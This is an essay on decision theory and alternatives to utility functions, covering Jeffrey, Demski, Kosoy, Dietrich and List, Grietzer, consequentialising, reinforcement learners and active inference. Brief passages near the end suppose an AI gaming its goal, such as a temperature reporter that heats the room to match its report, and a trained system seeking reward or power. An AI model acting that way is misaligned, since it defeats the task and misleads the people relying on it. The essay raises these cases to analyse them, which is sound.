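Because probabilities can depend on the option, an option can be desirable merely as a sign of something good. Broome's example is a game between selfish twins who think alike. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are one of the twins and are 90 per cent sure the other will act as you do. Acting nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect hers, and you get more by acting nasty whatever she does.

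Most people think a selfish player should therefore act nasty. Broome concludes that desirability may be a poor guide to decisions but still a good measure of value, since you would be justifiably pleased to learn that you were going to act nice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework of propositions from the rule for choosing among them. A causal decision theorist can keep the framework and replace the probabilities in the calculation with ones that reflect what each option would cause.

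### Demski's case against reductive utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory against a view that he calls *reductive utility*. It has three parts:

1. A rational agent's beliefs are about which physical configuration of the universe is the actual one.
2. Its preferences come from a utility function that assigns a number to each configuration.
3. That function is computable.

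Demski acknowledges that he hasn't seen anyone set out this view in full, but he thinks that many people assume much of it.

He objects that agents have preferences about things they can think about, and these are rarely physical configurations. Suppose someone wants her friends to be happy, as people did long before anyone knew about particles. Under reductive utility, her utility function still takes the positions of particles as its input, so it has to include a way to work out which particles make up a friend and whether that friend is happy.

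The difficulty grows when the agent changes its *ontology*, its view of what kinds of things exist. If it learns that its particles consist of smaller ones, a utility function defined on the old configurations no longer applies to the world as it now understands it. In Jeffrey's theory, "my friend is happy" has a desirability of its own. The agent can add propositions about particles later, but it then has to make their desirabilities consistent with the ones it already had.

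### The button

Demski's objection to the third part uses a button that an agent may press on any day. The result is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if the agent never does. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day.

A function on such strings is computable if some program can read a string and, after a finite time, print the function's value to any accuracy we ask for. Suppose a program did this for the button. Given the string of endless zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 after reading only finitely many digits, say the first 500. If we gave it a string with 500 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, although the correct value is 10. So no program computes this function, even approximately.

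An agent can still act sensibly on these preferences. In Demski's example, it starts with a probability of 1/4 that the press will come on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. As the days pass without a press, it revises these probabilities:

| Days without a press | Probability that someone will ever press it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
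| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

Calculating each row takes a few steps of arithmetic and no search through endless histories. "I press the button today" has a desirability of 10, so the agent presses it on the first day.

### Expectations that are hard to exploit

These probabilities were easy to revise because they followed a simple pattern, but real agents often can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Demski's preferred account of how such agents should revise their expectations draws on logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities over time, often before it could check the statements directly.

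The standard it meets is similar to avoiding money pumps. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares each statement to a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. If the agent kept pricing statements of a certain kind at 50 cents although they all turned out to be true, a trader who noticed the pattern could buy every share and make money indefinitely. Roughly, the prices meet the standard if no reasonably fast trading program that limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits from them.

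Demski wants to apply the same test to expectations about value. The agent may revise them in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. It then needs no utility function, only expectations about a quantity it may never be able to calculate.

The test does not stop an agent from putting things off forever. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, so pressing is worth 9 on day 1 and 9.5 on day 2, while never pressing is still worth −10. On day 1, an agent that is 99 per cent sure it will press on day 2 if it waits, and will otherwise never press, expects 0.99 × 9.5 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.305 from waiting, so it waits. If it is confident enough each day that it will press the next day, it will never press. A trader who bets against "someone will eventually press the button" can't collect, because no number of days without a press proves the statement false.

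Demski accepts that such an agent is coherent. The agent has examined its own reasoning as well as it can but is still wrong about what it will do. He adds that we might object strongly if an AI system behaved this way, and leaves open how to correct it.

### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, agrees that changing ontologies are a real problem but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirabilities after an observation, and would include a proof that agents built this way behave well. Demski hopes logical induction can provide all this, but his essay only sketches how.

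In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study an agent that splits a coarse proposition into finer ones it hadn't considered. For example, an arborist and a baker stop fighting over a rare orange once they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Their main principle is that an option's present desirability must equal the desirability the agent expects it to have, on average, after the split.

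Suppose the engineer has never thought about whether she would join for four days a week or five. She thinks there is an even chance that on reflection she would value four days at 0.8 and five at 0.2, and an even chance that she would value both at 0.5. If she is equally likely to join on either schedule, the value of joining averages 0.5, as the principle requires. If she decides now, she will therefore keep her current job, which she values at 0.6. But if she reflects first, she can join for four days in the first case, which is worth 0.8, and keep her job in the second, for an average of 0.7. London and Mohseni prove that under broad conditions an agent should expect to gain from refining its values in this way.

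Their model covers changes that add detail to what an agent already values. It assumes that the agent doesn't expect reflection to reveal that an option is impossible. So it doesn't cover someone who tries to please her grandfather's ghost and then stops believing in ghosts. She has to decide what to care about instead, and neither the averaging rule nor London and Mohseni's principle determines what that should be.

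Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and thinks theorists should understand the computable case thoroughly before they generalise. Preferences like those about the button may also leave an agent with no best policy. If waiting adds value, pressing the button a day later is always better, but never pressing it is worst of all. Demski answers that we should avoid excluding preferences that people might really have, and that an agent could aim to limit its losses where no best policy exists.

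Replacing the function with expectations doesn't always make the calculation possible either. In Kosoy's example, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The expected value of leaving the button alone is therefore uncomputable too. An agent could still use an estimate, and any estimate below 10 would be enough for it to decide to press the button itself. This helps Demski's case, but it makes his proposal depend even more on the rules for revising estimates, which he hasn't fully worked out.

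Finally, Kosoy argues that an agent can change its ontology and keep a utility function. The function can be about people, or whatever else the agent cares about, and the agent can learn how particles make up people without changing what the function applies to. Kosoy's own framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, takes this approach and replaces ordinary expectations with ones that allow for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Kosoy concedes that it has drawbacks, chiefly the monotonicity principle, which restricts the preferences it can represent. Demski later agreed that his essay argued only for a plausible alternative to one view of utility functions.

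### How directly the theory evaluates options

Jeffrey's engineer can start by judging that joining has a desirability of 0.5, without first scoring success and failure. If she also judges that failure is worth 0 and that success and failure are equally likely, she can work backwards to conclude that success must be worth 1. The planner in the earlier program could only work forwards, from outcome scores to option totals.

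Her judgement about joining still has to agree with her judgements about how it could turn out. If she valued joining at 0.7 but kept the same values and chances for success and failure, she would break the averaging rule. Her numbers may still come from a function on complete worlds, since such a function and a probability for each world are enough to calculate the desirability of any proposition by averaging. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk with the same title as Jeffrey's book, uses a ranking derived this way as his standard example. Jeffrey's theory shows that the standard of rationality can be stated without a function on outcomes, but it doesn't show that no agent has one.

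Demski also finds it easier to believe that people have expectations about propositions than that they have a utility function. He offers this claim about how minds work as an impression, without experiments to support it.

A more thoroughly direct view would let the engineer choose without averaging over outcomes. She might rank joining below staying because she promised her team she would stay, even though, after counting the broken promise, she ranks every way joining could turn out above staying. Jeffrey's averaging axiom rules out that combination of rankings.

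## Weighing reasons for options without ranking outcomes

An engineer who stays because of her promise in this way breaks Savage's rules as well as Jeffrey's, but her thinking is easy to follow. She remembers her promise to her colleagues, sees that it counts against leaving, and deliberates no further.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has asked whether decision theory leaves room for deliberation. An expected utility calculation starts from probabilities and utilities that the agent already has. While deliberating, an agent might notice that her colleagues depend on her and ask how much that matters, but the calculation represents neither step. In 1991 Pettit argued that people want a prospect because of the properties they believe it has, and that a theory that starts with preferences between whole prospects leaves those properties out.

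A defender of utilities can reply that an attitude can affect what an agent does without appearing in her thoughts. Pettit himself, writing with Michael Smith in 1990, held that a desire can help to produce an action from the background. An engineer who thinks "they need me" is thinking about her colleagues, not her desire to help them, but she may still have that desire. So what she thinks about doesn't settle whether she has utilities, or how the considerations she thinks about turn into a preference.

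### Valuing in different ways

Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) argues that we value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. We love some people, respect others and admire a piece of work, and these attitudes lead us to notice, feel and do different things. Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996) gives the example of parents who feel proud when their children do well but only mild regret when the children are in danger. We would not say that these parents love their children.

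Anderson holds that actions express these attitudes. Suppose the engineer respects her colleagues and therefore tells them in person that she may leave, before they hear it from a recruiter. Telling them might have good effects, but she needn't be trying to produce any. Telling them is how someone in her situation shows respect. Anderson also holds that most states of affairs are worth caring about only because the people, animals and things in them are. Expected utility theory instead starts with the value of outcomes. If two goods have no common measure, Anderson thinks it makes no sense to maximise their value.

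Piper accepts much of this but objects to one of Anderson's conditions, that a person can value something in a particular way only where shared social norms exist for expressing it. Her counterexample is a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to an expensive restaurant and hands her what looks like a ring box, containing a ceramic pin with a clown's face. He plainly cares about her but fails to show it in any way she can understand. Anderson says that a society without adequate norms ought to invent them, and Piper replies that its members must then already have the attitudes that the norms would express.

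If Piper is right, a utility theorist can ask how strong an attitude is independently of any action that expresses it. That alone does not give the theorist a utility function. The engineer may know that she deeply respects her team and that the start-up excites her, without having a common unit for comparing the two.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) describes *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons and are not weighed against them. In one of his examples, Ann comes home exhausted and a friend offers her an investment that she must accept or refuse that night. She refuses because she is too tired to trust her judgement, not because she has concluded that the investment is bad. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment's merits, rather than a drawback of the investment.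 Raz thinks that promises and orders work in a similar way. A promise gives someone a reason to do what she promised and also a reason to disregard some of the reasons against it.

Suppose the engineer has promised to stay until her team's product ships, and that the promise has a weight of 5 and the start-up's higher pay a weight of 3. She turns down the original offer whether the promise only outweighs the pay or excludes it as a reason. The two accounts differ only if the start-up raises its offer. If the promise only outweighs the pay, an offer with a weight of 6 would change her decision. If the promise excludes the pay, no offer would change it, although a reason outside the promise's scope, such as a sick child in another city, still might.

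Expected utility theory accounts well for Ann's case. Her judgement is weak evidence when she is tired, so finding the investment attractive should hardly change her probability that it will pay off. The promise is harder to explain this way, because the engineer's judgement about the pay is sound. She knows exactly how much more she would earn and how much she would enjoy it.

### A model that builds preferences out of reasons

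Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a formal answer to Pettit's worry. They call a proposition a *motivating reason* if its being true of an alternative can affect the agent's preference for that alternative. Let M be the set of reasons that motivate her in her present state of mind. To compare two alternatives x and y, she collects the members of M that are true of each. A *weighing relation*, written ≥, ranks the two collections, and her preference follows:

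x ≿ y exactly when {reasons in M true of x} ≥ {reasons in M true of y}.

They prove that one weighing relation can account for her preferences in all her states of mind if and only if two conditions hold:

- She is indifferent between alternatives of which the same motivating reasons are true.
- If new reasons begin to motivate her but none is true of either alternative, her preference between those two stays the same.

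Dietrich and List discuss an apparent exception to the second condition. A man who prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant starts to care about whether dinner comes with Bordeaux and switches to the vegan restaurant, even though neither place serves wine. They answer that he must also have begun to care about sophisticated food, which the vegan restaurant does serve. This explanation is believable for this diner, but a theorist who may always add another reason can protect the condition against any evidence.

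The job example shows how the model works when reasons simply add up. Suppose three reasons can motivate the engineer. "I have a reliable income" has a weight of 0.4 and is true if she keeps the job or the start-up succeeds. "I stay with my team" has a weight of 0.2 and is true only of the job. "I run my own projects" has a weight of 0.6 and is true only of success. None of the three is true of failure. With all of them in M, the job scores 0.6, success 1 and failure 0, which are her original utilities. Other states of mind give other results:

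| Reasons that motivate her | Staying | Joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, team and own projects | 0.6 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Income and own projects | 0.4 | 0.5 | Join |
| Income and team | 0.6 | 0.2 | Stay |
| Own projects only | 0 | 0.3 | Join |

Deliberation can therefore change her choice without any new information. If she stops thinking of the team, her current job drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and she joins the start-up. In Dietrich and List's example, a workaholic recovers from an illness and stops organising life around work. In standard theory, learning can change only preferences between uncertain prospects, and the utilities of complete outcomes stay fixed.

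The model can also account for Sen's dinner guest. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) let the properties that motivate someone include facts about the context, so "this is the last apple" can move the guest when "this is an apple" does not. The model can also represent exclusion, because the theorem about the weighing relation still holds when some reasons crowd out others, so that no state of mind contains both. If the promise crowds out pay, a higher salary makes no difference. The model doesn't explain why a promise should crowd out pay but not the needs of a sick child.

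The set M may also change with the pair of options on offer, which can make choices cyclic. Dietrich and List imagine three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer attends only to the features that distinguish the two cars she is comparing. She puts speed before size, the environment before speed, and size before the environment. She therefore picks the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. This explains her cycle, but a dealer could still charge her for going round it, just as the dean charged the professor.

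The agent in this model still ranks outcomes. For uncertain prospects, Dietrich and List assume that the agent maximises expected utility in each state of mind, and the utility of an outcome is the weight of the motivating reasons true of it. They present standard theory as the special case in which M is fixed and large enough to place no limits on the utilities. Their engineer has a utility function at every moment, and the model explains where it comes from and why it might change.

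Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, sees the model as close to multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool for scoring options by their features, except that the model also lets the features vary. He doubts that it captures everything we call a reason. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, even though it rains whether you carry one or not and you don't value the rain. It is a reason because you value staying dry, and the rain makes the umbrella a way to do that. Likewise, "the start-up has just found a large investor" is a reason for the engineer to join because it makes success more likely, though it doesn't increase how much she would enjoy success.

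This distinction weakens some of the case for weighing reasons directly. When people list the pros and cons of an option, many of the items are its likely consequences, and a list of these may be a rough estimate of expected utility. Promises and expressions of respect are better evidence for a separate kind of reasoning, because they seem to count for or against an act itself.

### When the consequences are too uncertain to estimate

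Weighing reasons may also help someone who can't estimate the outcomes. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The direct effects favour the nets. But saving children from malaria may raise or lower the later population, which may affect economic growth, technology and the use of resources. Each of these effects could be good or bad for people in the distant future, and nobody has a principled way to put numbers on them.

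Suppose the direct effects favour the nets by 10 units. A donor could add her best guess about the long-run effects. Or she could use a range for them, say from 1,000 units against the nets to 1,000 in their favour, which puts the total between −990 and 1,010. If she prefers an option only when it is better across the whole range, she has no preference between the charities.

On a reasons-based approach, a donor can instead give weight only to the reasons that she has a principled way of weighing. She gives the long-run reasons, as a group, a weight of zero as long as they point in different directions, and so she donates to buy nets. This differs from believing that the long-run effects cancel out. Someone who expected them to cancel exactly would change her mind on hearing one more long-run argument worth 11 units against the nets. The reasons-based donor would add that argument to the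 group, find that she still can't weigh the group, and leave its weight at zero. She treats her guesses about the distant future much as Ann treats her tired judgement of the investment.

The drawback is that the reasons she sets aside may concern by far the largest effects of her choice. The line between reasons she can weigh and reasons she can't is also partly arbitrary, though so are the ends of the range in the previous method. She also still weighs mostly outcomes, such as children surviving. She doesn't have to evaluate complete outcomes, which no one can do here, but she still has to compare the parts she can foresee.

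### Practices without final goals

Peli Grietzer goes further in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). He argues that rational people have no final goals and instead fit their actions to practices such as mathematics, friendship and sport.

His main case is an account of good mathematics by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. Tao lists many qualities that mathematical work can have, including elegance, rigour and clear exposition. He observes that work with one of these qualities tends to lead to work with the others, and that the best work is part of a longer story that later mathematicians continue. We could read this as a goal of producing as many elegant proofs and strong theorems as possible, plus a strategy of following one's sense of which ideas are fruitful.

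Grietzer thinks this reading gets mathematicians' reasoning backwards. When a fertile idea has led to many elegant proofs, mathematicians take the proofs as a sign that the idea was excellent. They don't conclude that its fertility mattered only as a means to the proofs. People similarly defend research in quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible, without meaning that the research is valuable only because of the technology.

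Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for evaluating actions, and resources for acting. Actions that score highly by these standards reliably, though not always, cause more high-scoring actions later. A good proof, for example, gives other mathematicians new techniques and sharpens their sense of what a good proof is. A mathematician who wants mathematics to flourish therefore promotes it by doing good mathematics. His general formula is "promote x x-ingly". A kind person, for instance, wants more kindness in the future but will promote it only by kind means.

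The formula is workable only where acting well is an effective way to bring about more acting well. Grietzer claims that in ordinary circumstances the most excellent mathematical work is also roughly the best *mathematical* way to promote future excellence. He does not claim that it promotes future excellence better than actions outside mathematics would. He also admits exceptions within mathematics. If a billionaire promised $100 billion for research on condition that the eminent mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than any theorem. He cites Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably resort to fraud, and concludes that science depends on people who promote it scientifically.

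Grietzer still keeps scores, but he gives them to actions. For virtues such as kindness, he proposes that an agent choose the action with the highest value of

f(kindness of this action) + g(expected total kindness of her later actions).

Both functions have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can reach 10 and g can reach 2, and someone has painful news for a friend:

| Action | This action | Later actions | Total |
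|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him gently today | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Wait a day to learn how to say it better | 8.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Deceive him to win a post where she could do great good | 1 | 2 | 3 |

She gives up a little kindness now for a useful gain later, but no later gain could justify the deception.

At the moment of choice, this agent maximises. Grietzer concedes in a note that we may be able to describe such people as maximising expected utility, with a function that looks unnatural. He departs from the standard picture in what the function depends on. He counts an agent as a consequentialist if the utility she gives to a complete history of the world hardly changes when we change only whether she performs the act in question. The kind agent is not a consequentialist by this test, because replacing her gentle words with a deception lowers the utility by 8 points even if everything else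 stays the same.

He also denies that the total value of a practice means much to anyone outside it. A planner who wanted to maximise excellence in philosophy would have to decide whether to fill the universe with repetitions of ancient Greek thought, and Grietzer thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A philosopher trying to write a good paper doesn't face this question. This is a fair point against the planner, but Grietzer's own rule for kindness still relies on an expected total, though only for one person's later actions and with a limit on how much it counts.

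The engineer's choice shows a larger gap in Grietzer's account. Both jobs belong to the same practice, and the principle "promote engineering by good engineering" rules out sabotaging a competitor but doesn't determine which job she should take. Where practices compete for someone's time or money, Grietzer relies on virtues such as care, kindness and honesty to guide how that person divides it. These don't settle the engineer's choice either, since she could take either job kindly and honestly. His account better describes how people work within a career than how they choose one.

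### Putting the manner of acting into the outcome

The main reply to all these views is that "I kept my promise" and "I treated them with respect" are facts about how things turned out. If the agent cares about them, they belong in the description of the outcome, and she can go on maximising utility. Philosophers call this *consequentialising*, and in 1993 James Dreier argued that it works for any plausible moral theory.

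Suppose the engineer thinks she should keep her promise to the team even if breaking it would somehow stop two colleagues from breaking promises just as serious. A function that subtracts 1 for every broken promise gives the wrong result, because keeping hers leads to two breaches and breaking it leads to one. The function has to subtract more for her own breaches than for other people's, say 10 for each of hers and 1 for each of theirs.

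Even if the two breaches would be her own, next month, she thinks she should keep her word today. But if the function assigns −10 to each of her breaches, whenever it happens, keeping today's promise scores −20 and breaking it scores −10. To give the right verdict, the function must also treat today's breach as worse than later ones.

| What breaking the promise would prevent | What the function subtracts | Keep | Break | Higher |
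|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two breaches by colleagues | 1 for every breach | −2 | −1 | Break |
| Two breaches by colleagues | 10 for hers, 1 for theirs | −2 | −10 | Keep |
| Two of her own breaches next month | 10 for hers, 1 for theirs | −20 | −10 | Break |
| Two of her own breaches next month | 10 for hers today, 1 for any other | −2 | −10 | Keep |

The function is now relative to the agent and to the time. Each colleague needs a different function, although they all follow the same moral rule, and the engineer needs a new one every day. Grietzer's rule is also relative to agent and time, since it lets the agent's present action count for more than all her later ones.

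Some philosophers think that letting the ranking of outcomes vary from person to person concedes the argument. Campbell Brown, for example, held in 2011 that a theory is consequentialist only if it ranks outcomes in the same way for everyone. That matters in ethics, but such variation is no problem for decision theory, which has always let different people have different utilities.

Making the utility function relative to time creates a bigger problem. Suppose that next month the engineer could break one promise and thereby avoid breaking two the month after. Today's function assigns −1 to the single breach and −2 to the two later ones together, so today she should hope to break her word. Next month's function assigns −10 to the single breach, so when the time comes she should keep it. If only today's function guided her, she would have a reason to arrange now for her future self to break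 a promise. People who take promises seriously don't plan like this. A theorist can assign negative utility to making such arrangements, but the theorist would again be choosing a number because we already know what the person should do.

The finished function makes some predictions, unlike a function that gives 1 to whatever an agent's policy prescribes. With these numbers, the engineer would break her promise to prevent eleven breaches by other people, and she would accept a risk of breaking it of up to one in ten to prevent a single one. If she does have limits like these, the function explains something about her. If no number of breaches and no salary would move her, it is wrong to give breaking her promise a finite disutility. An infinite disutility is no better, because it would give her the same extreme attitude to tiny risks as the engineer with a horror of failure.

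The function is less useful for explaining why she keeps the promise. The theorist chose the 10 by asking which verdicts the promise supports, so the promise explains the number. Someone who is unsure whether she may break her word can't get the answer from the function, because nobody can fill in the number until she has decided. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviews a book by José Luis Bermúdez that asks whether the same theory can guide, assess and explain decisions. Consequentialising does best at assessing decisions, which only requires a function that ranks the right act highest.

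A defender can answer that many people do want to have kept their word. If the engineer has that desire, it can help cause her choice, and Pettit and Smith's distinction explains why she needn't think about it while she deliberates. This is the most promising version of the reply, but it makes a claim about her mind that could be false. She might care about her colleagues and think her promise binds her, yet have no particular desire to have kept her word.

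A utility function fitted to a person's choices treats their mistakes as preferences. A loyal friend might go home because he never notices when people hint that they need help. If he becomes more perceptive, he will start to stay, and his new choices will score worse on the function fitted to his earlier ones. We would have predicted the change by supposing that he was loyal and had missed the hints.

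### What produces a virtuous policy

Calling him loyal tells us roughly what he will do, but not how he works it out. This gap now matters in practice to people who want to build AI systems around virtues. The essay *Aligning to Virtues* recommends giving such systems integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness. It argues that a system with a goal has an incentive to gain power, and that fixed rules are too crude. For instance, a system could obey a rule against lying and still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that others have understood her. Commenters asked whom the system should be kind to and what it should be dutiful towards.

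Even with those answers, a programmer would not know how to make a program act loyally. The expected utility planner had a general way to turn its predictions into a choice, but nobody has an equally general method for loyalty. The programmer could write separate instructions for when a friend is ill, when someone insults a friend and so on. But she would have to write more for each new situation, and the program would have no instructions for situations she had not foreseen. Defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue includes practical wisdom, which covers predicting consequences and judging what a situation calls for. The programmer would still need a way to build that ability.

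Grietzer's formula is a partial answer because it describes a mechanism in which an agent rates each action for kindness, adds the limited allowance for later kindness, and takes the action with the highest total. Most of the difficulty is now in producing the ratings. He suggests that a language model could supply them during training, and that the trained system could then serve as the basis for a better rater, with human experts checking that its grasp of kindness had improved. He proposes this as a research direction and reports no trials of it.

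For some simple virtues, though, the policy is easier to write down than any goal behind it. Suppose we want a machine to report a room's temperature honestly. If its goal is to make the reported number match the temperature, it can succeed by reporting a number and then heating the room to match. To prevent this, we would have to add that the machine must not influence the temperature for the sake of the match. An instruction to read the thermometer and display the result avoids the problem without mentioning a goal.

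## Procedures that choose without a separate evaluation of outcomes

Most agents have several options and need a way to choose one, unlike a machine that only displays a thermometer reading. The expected utility planner chooses by scoring outcomes, but other procedures choose without scoring any outcome.

### Proposing, promoting and acting

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, divides deliberation into three steps. The agent *proposes* candidates, *promotes* some of them over others, and *acts* on the result. The expected utility planner proposes by going through its list of options, promotes by comparing their expected utilities, and acts when something carries out the option it returns. Sourbut calls his analysis speculative and intends it to cover animals, bureaucracies and natural selection as well as computer programs.

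The promoting step can use a utility function, but it can also work without one. Suppose the engineer has five offers. She compares two of them, drops the one she likes less, and compares the other with the next offer, until only one is left. She has chosen an offer without giving any of them a number. If her comparisons are complete and transitive, we can number the offers afterwards in the order she ranks them. These numbers represent only order, though, so we can't use them to work out which lotteries over the offers she would accept.

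If the comparisons made by Dietrich and List's car buyer form a cycle, we can't even do that. In a knockout, she ends up with whichever car she looks at last. If she starts with the Beetle and the Hybrid, the Beetle wins and then loses to the Hummer. If she starts with the Hummer and the Beetle, the Hummer wins and then loses to the Hybrid.

The acting step doesn't have to pick a single candidate either. Natural selection makes some genomes more common and others rarer, and usually keeps many of them. Sourbut treats choosing one candidate as the extreme case, in which the weight of every other candidate drops to zero.

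An agent can also combine the steps. Sourbut calls it a *reaction* when a situation brings up only one candidate, as with a reflex or a firm habit, so that promotion involves no choice. He admits that his definition then applies to nearly everything, even a rock, which can be described as always proposing the one thing it does. The scheme therefore can't show whether something deliberates, but it can help identify which step accounts for an agent's good choices.

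The proposing step often determines what an agent chooses. If the engineer never thinks of lying to the recruiter, she needs no negative utility for lying. Sourbut thinks that most discussions pay too much attention to how agents rank candidates and too little to where good candidates come from. Similarly, Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the values of people and other animals lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities, as well as in any values they store for actions or outcomes. Suppose the engineer divides her possible futures into those with her team and those without it. She then counts a transfer to another department as leaving and a move to a start-up that hires the whole team as staying, so her loyalty shapes the decision before she scores any option.

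### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

A robot that delivers letters upstairs can take the lift or the ramp. Its programmer gives it one adjustable number, or *weight*, for each. The robot takes the lift with probability

P(lift) = e^w(lift) / (e^w(lift) + e^w(ramp)).

Both weights start at 0, so the odds are even. After each trip the robot receives a reward, and two changes follow:

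- The weight of the action it took rises by step size × reward × (1 − the probability it gave that action).
- The weight of the other action falls by the same amount.

Suppose the step size is 0.5, and the robot takes the lift and receives a reward of 1. Each weight changes by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, to 0.25 for the lift and −0.25 for the ramp. The probability of taking the lift rises to about 0.62. A second rewarded trip by lift raises it to about 0.71. This procedure is a simple *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts a policy in the direction that raises the average reward.

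The weights behave differently from utilities. Suppose the lift always earns 1 and the ramp always earns 0. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility. But if this robot's first trip is up the ramp, the ramp's weight now rises by 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the lift's weight falls by the same amount. The robot then takes the ramp, the worse option, more than 99 per cent of the time. With the original rewards, the same trip would have left the weights unchanged. Programmers usually reduce this problem by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, which brings a kind of evaluation back into training.

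Other robots store values instead. A *value learner* keeps an estimate of the reward for each action. After each choice, it moves the chosen action's estimate halfway towards the reward received, using the same step size. Two rewarded trips raise the lift's estimate from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, and further trips bring it close to 1. These estimates are values of actions, and the robot may not represent the fact that the lift leads upstairs, whereas a planner predicts where each action leads and scores the result.

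The three designs behave differently when the lift breaks down. Suppose the value learner estimates the lift's value at 0.5 and the ramp's at 0.4, and chooses the option with the higher estimate.

| Robot | What it uses to choose | What happens when the lift breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learner | A probability of 0.62 for the lift | A failed trip earns 0 and changes nothing. A rewarded trip up the ramp lowers the probability to 0.47. |
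| Value learner | An estimate for each action | One failed trip lowers the lift's estimate to 0.25, so it switches to the ramp. |
| Planner | Predicted outcomes and a score for each | If it learns of the breakdown beforehand, it takes the ramp without a failed trip. |

Many practical systems combine these methods. For example, an actor-critic system uses its critic as an evaluator during training, but designers can then remove the critic and deploy only the actor, which chooses without an evaluator.

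The reward shaped the trained robot's weights, but that doesn't make it the robot's utility function. Suppose the robot has a camera, and during training the lift is always behind the left-hand door. One programmer rewards the robot for taking the lift, and another rewards it for going through the left-hand door. They give the same rewards on every trip, so they produce the same weights. If someone later swaps the doors, the robot's behaviour will depend on how it generalises from its training, and the programmers' different intentions will make no difference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, notes that systems often fail to adopt the reward as their effective utility function, especially in situations unlike their training. A more sophisticated system might come to represent the reward and seek it, but that would be only one possible result of training.

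### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, seems to remove utility more thoroughly. It describes an agent as a predictor that tries to avoid surprise. In Levine's version, the agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce the observations it receives. It also has a *goal distribution*, g, which assigns a high probability to the observations it prefers. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so it is large when g(x) is small. For example, if an agent's goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, a lower body temperature is surprising, so the agent puts on a coat to avoid it.

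The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ).

Here xₜ and zₜ are the observation and hidden state at step t. The agent computes both terms from its predictions of what would happen if it followed π. The first term adds up how surprising the observations would be under the goal distribution. The second is the *mutual information* between state and observation, or how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from each observation.

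Minimising free energy is the same as maximising expected utility if we leave out the second term and set u(x) = log g(x). To convert the engineer's utilities into goal probabilities, we raise e to the power of each and divide by the total. This gives 0.49 for success, 0.33 for the job and 0.18 for failure, with surprises of 0.71, 1.11 and 1.71. Joining has an expected surprise of (0.71 + 1.71) / 2 = 1.21 and staying has 1.11, so she stays, by the same margin of 0.1 as before.

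Levine points out that any bounded utility function on observations can take this form, once we add a suitable constant. The first term is therefore still a utility, written as a log probability. It is narrower than a utility function on complete histories, because it depends only on what the agent observes. A parent with a goal distribution of this kind would be as satisfied by convincing reports that her child was safe as by the child's safety.

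The information term does depart from evaluating outcomes through a utility function. Suppose the start-up succeeds exactly when its product works, and the engineer can find out whether it works only by joining. Joining gives her log 2, or 0.69, of information, and staying gives her none. The free energy of joining falls to 1.21 − 0.69 = 0.52, while that of staying remains at 1.11, so she now joins.

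Her choice also depends on the unit of utility. If we multiply all her utilities by 10 before converting them, the difference in expected surprise grows to 1, which is more than 0.69, so she stays. That change of unit would not affect her choice in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

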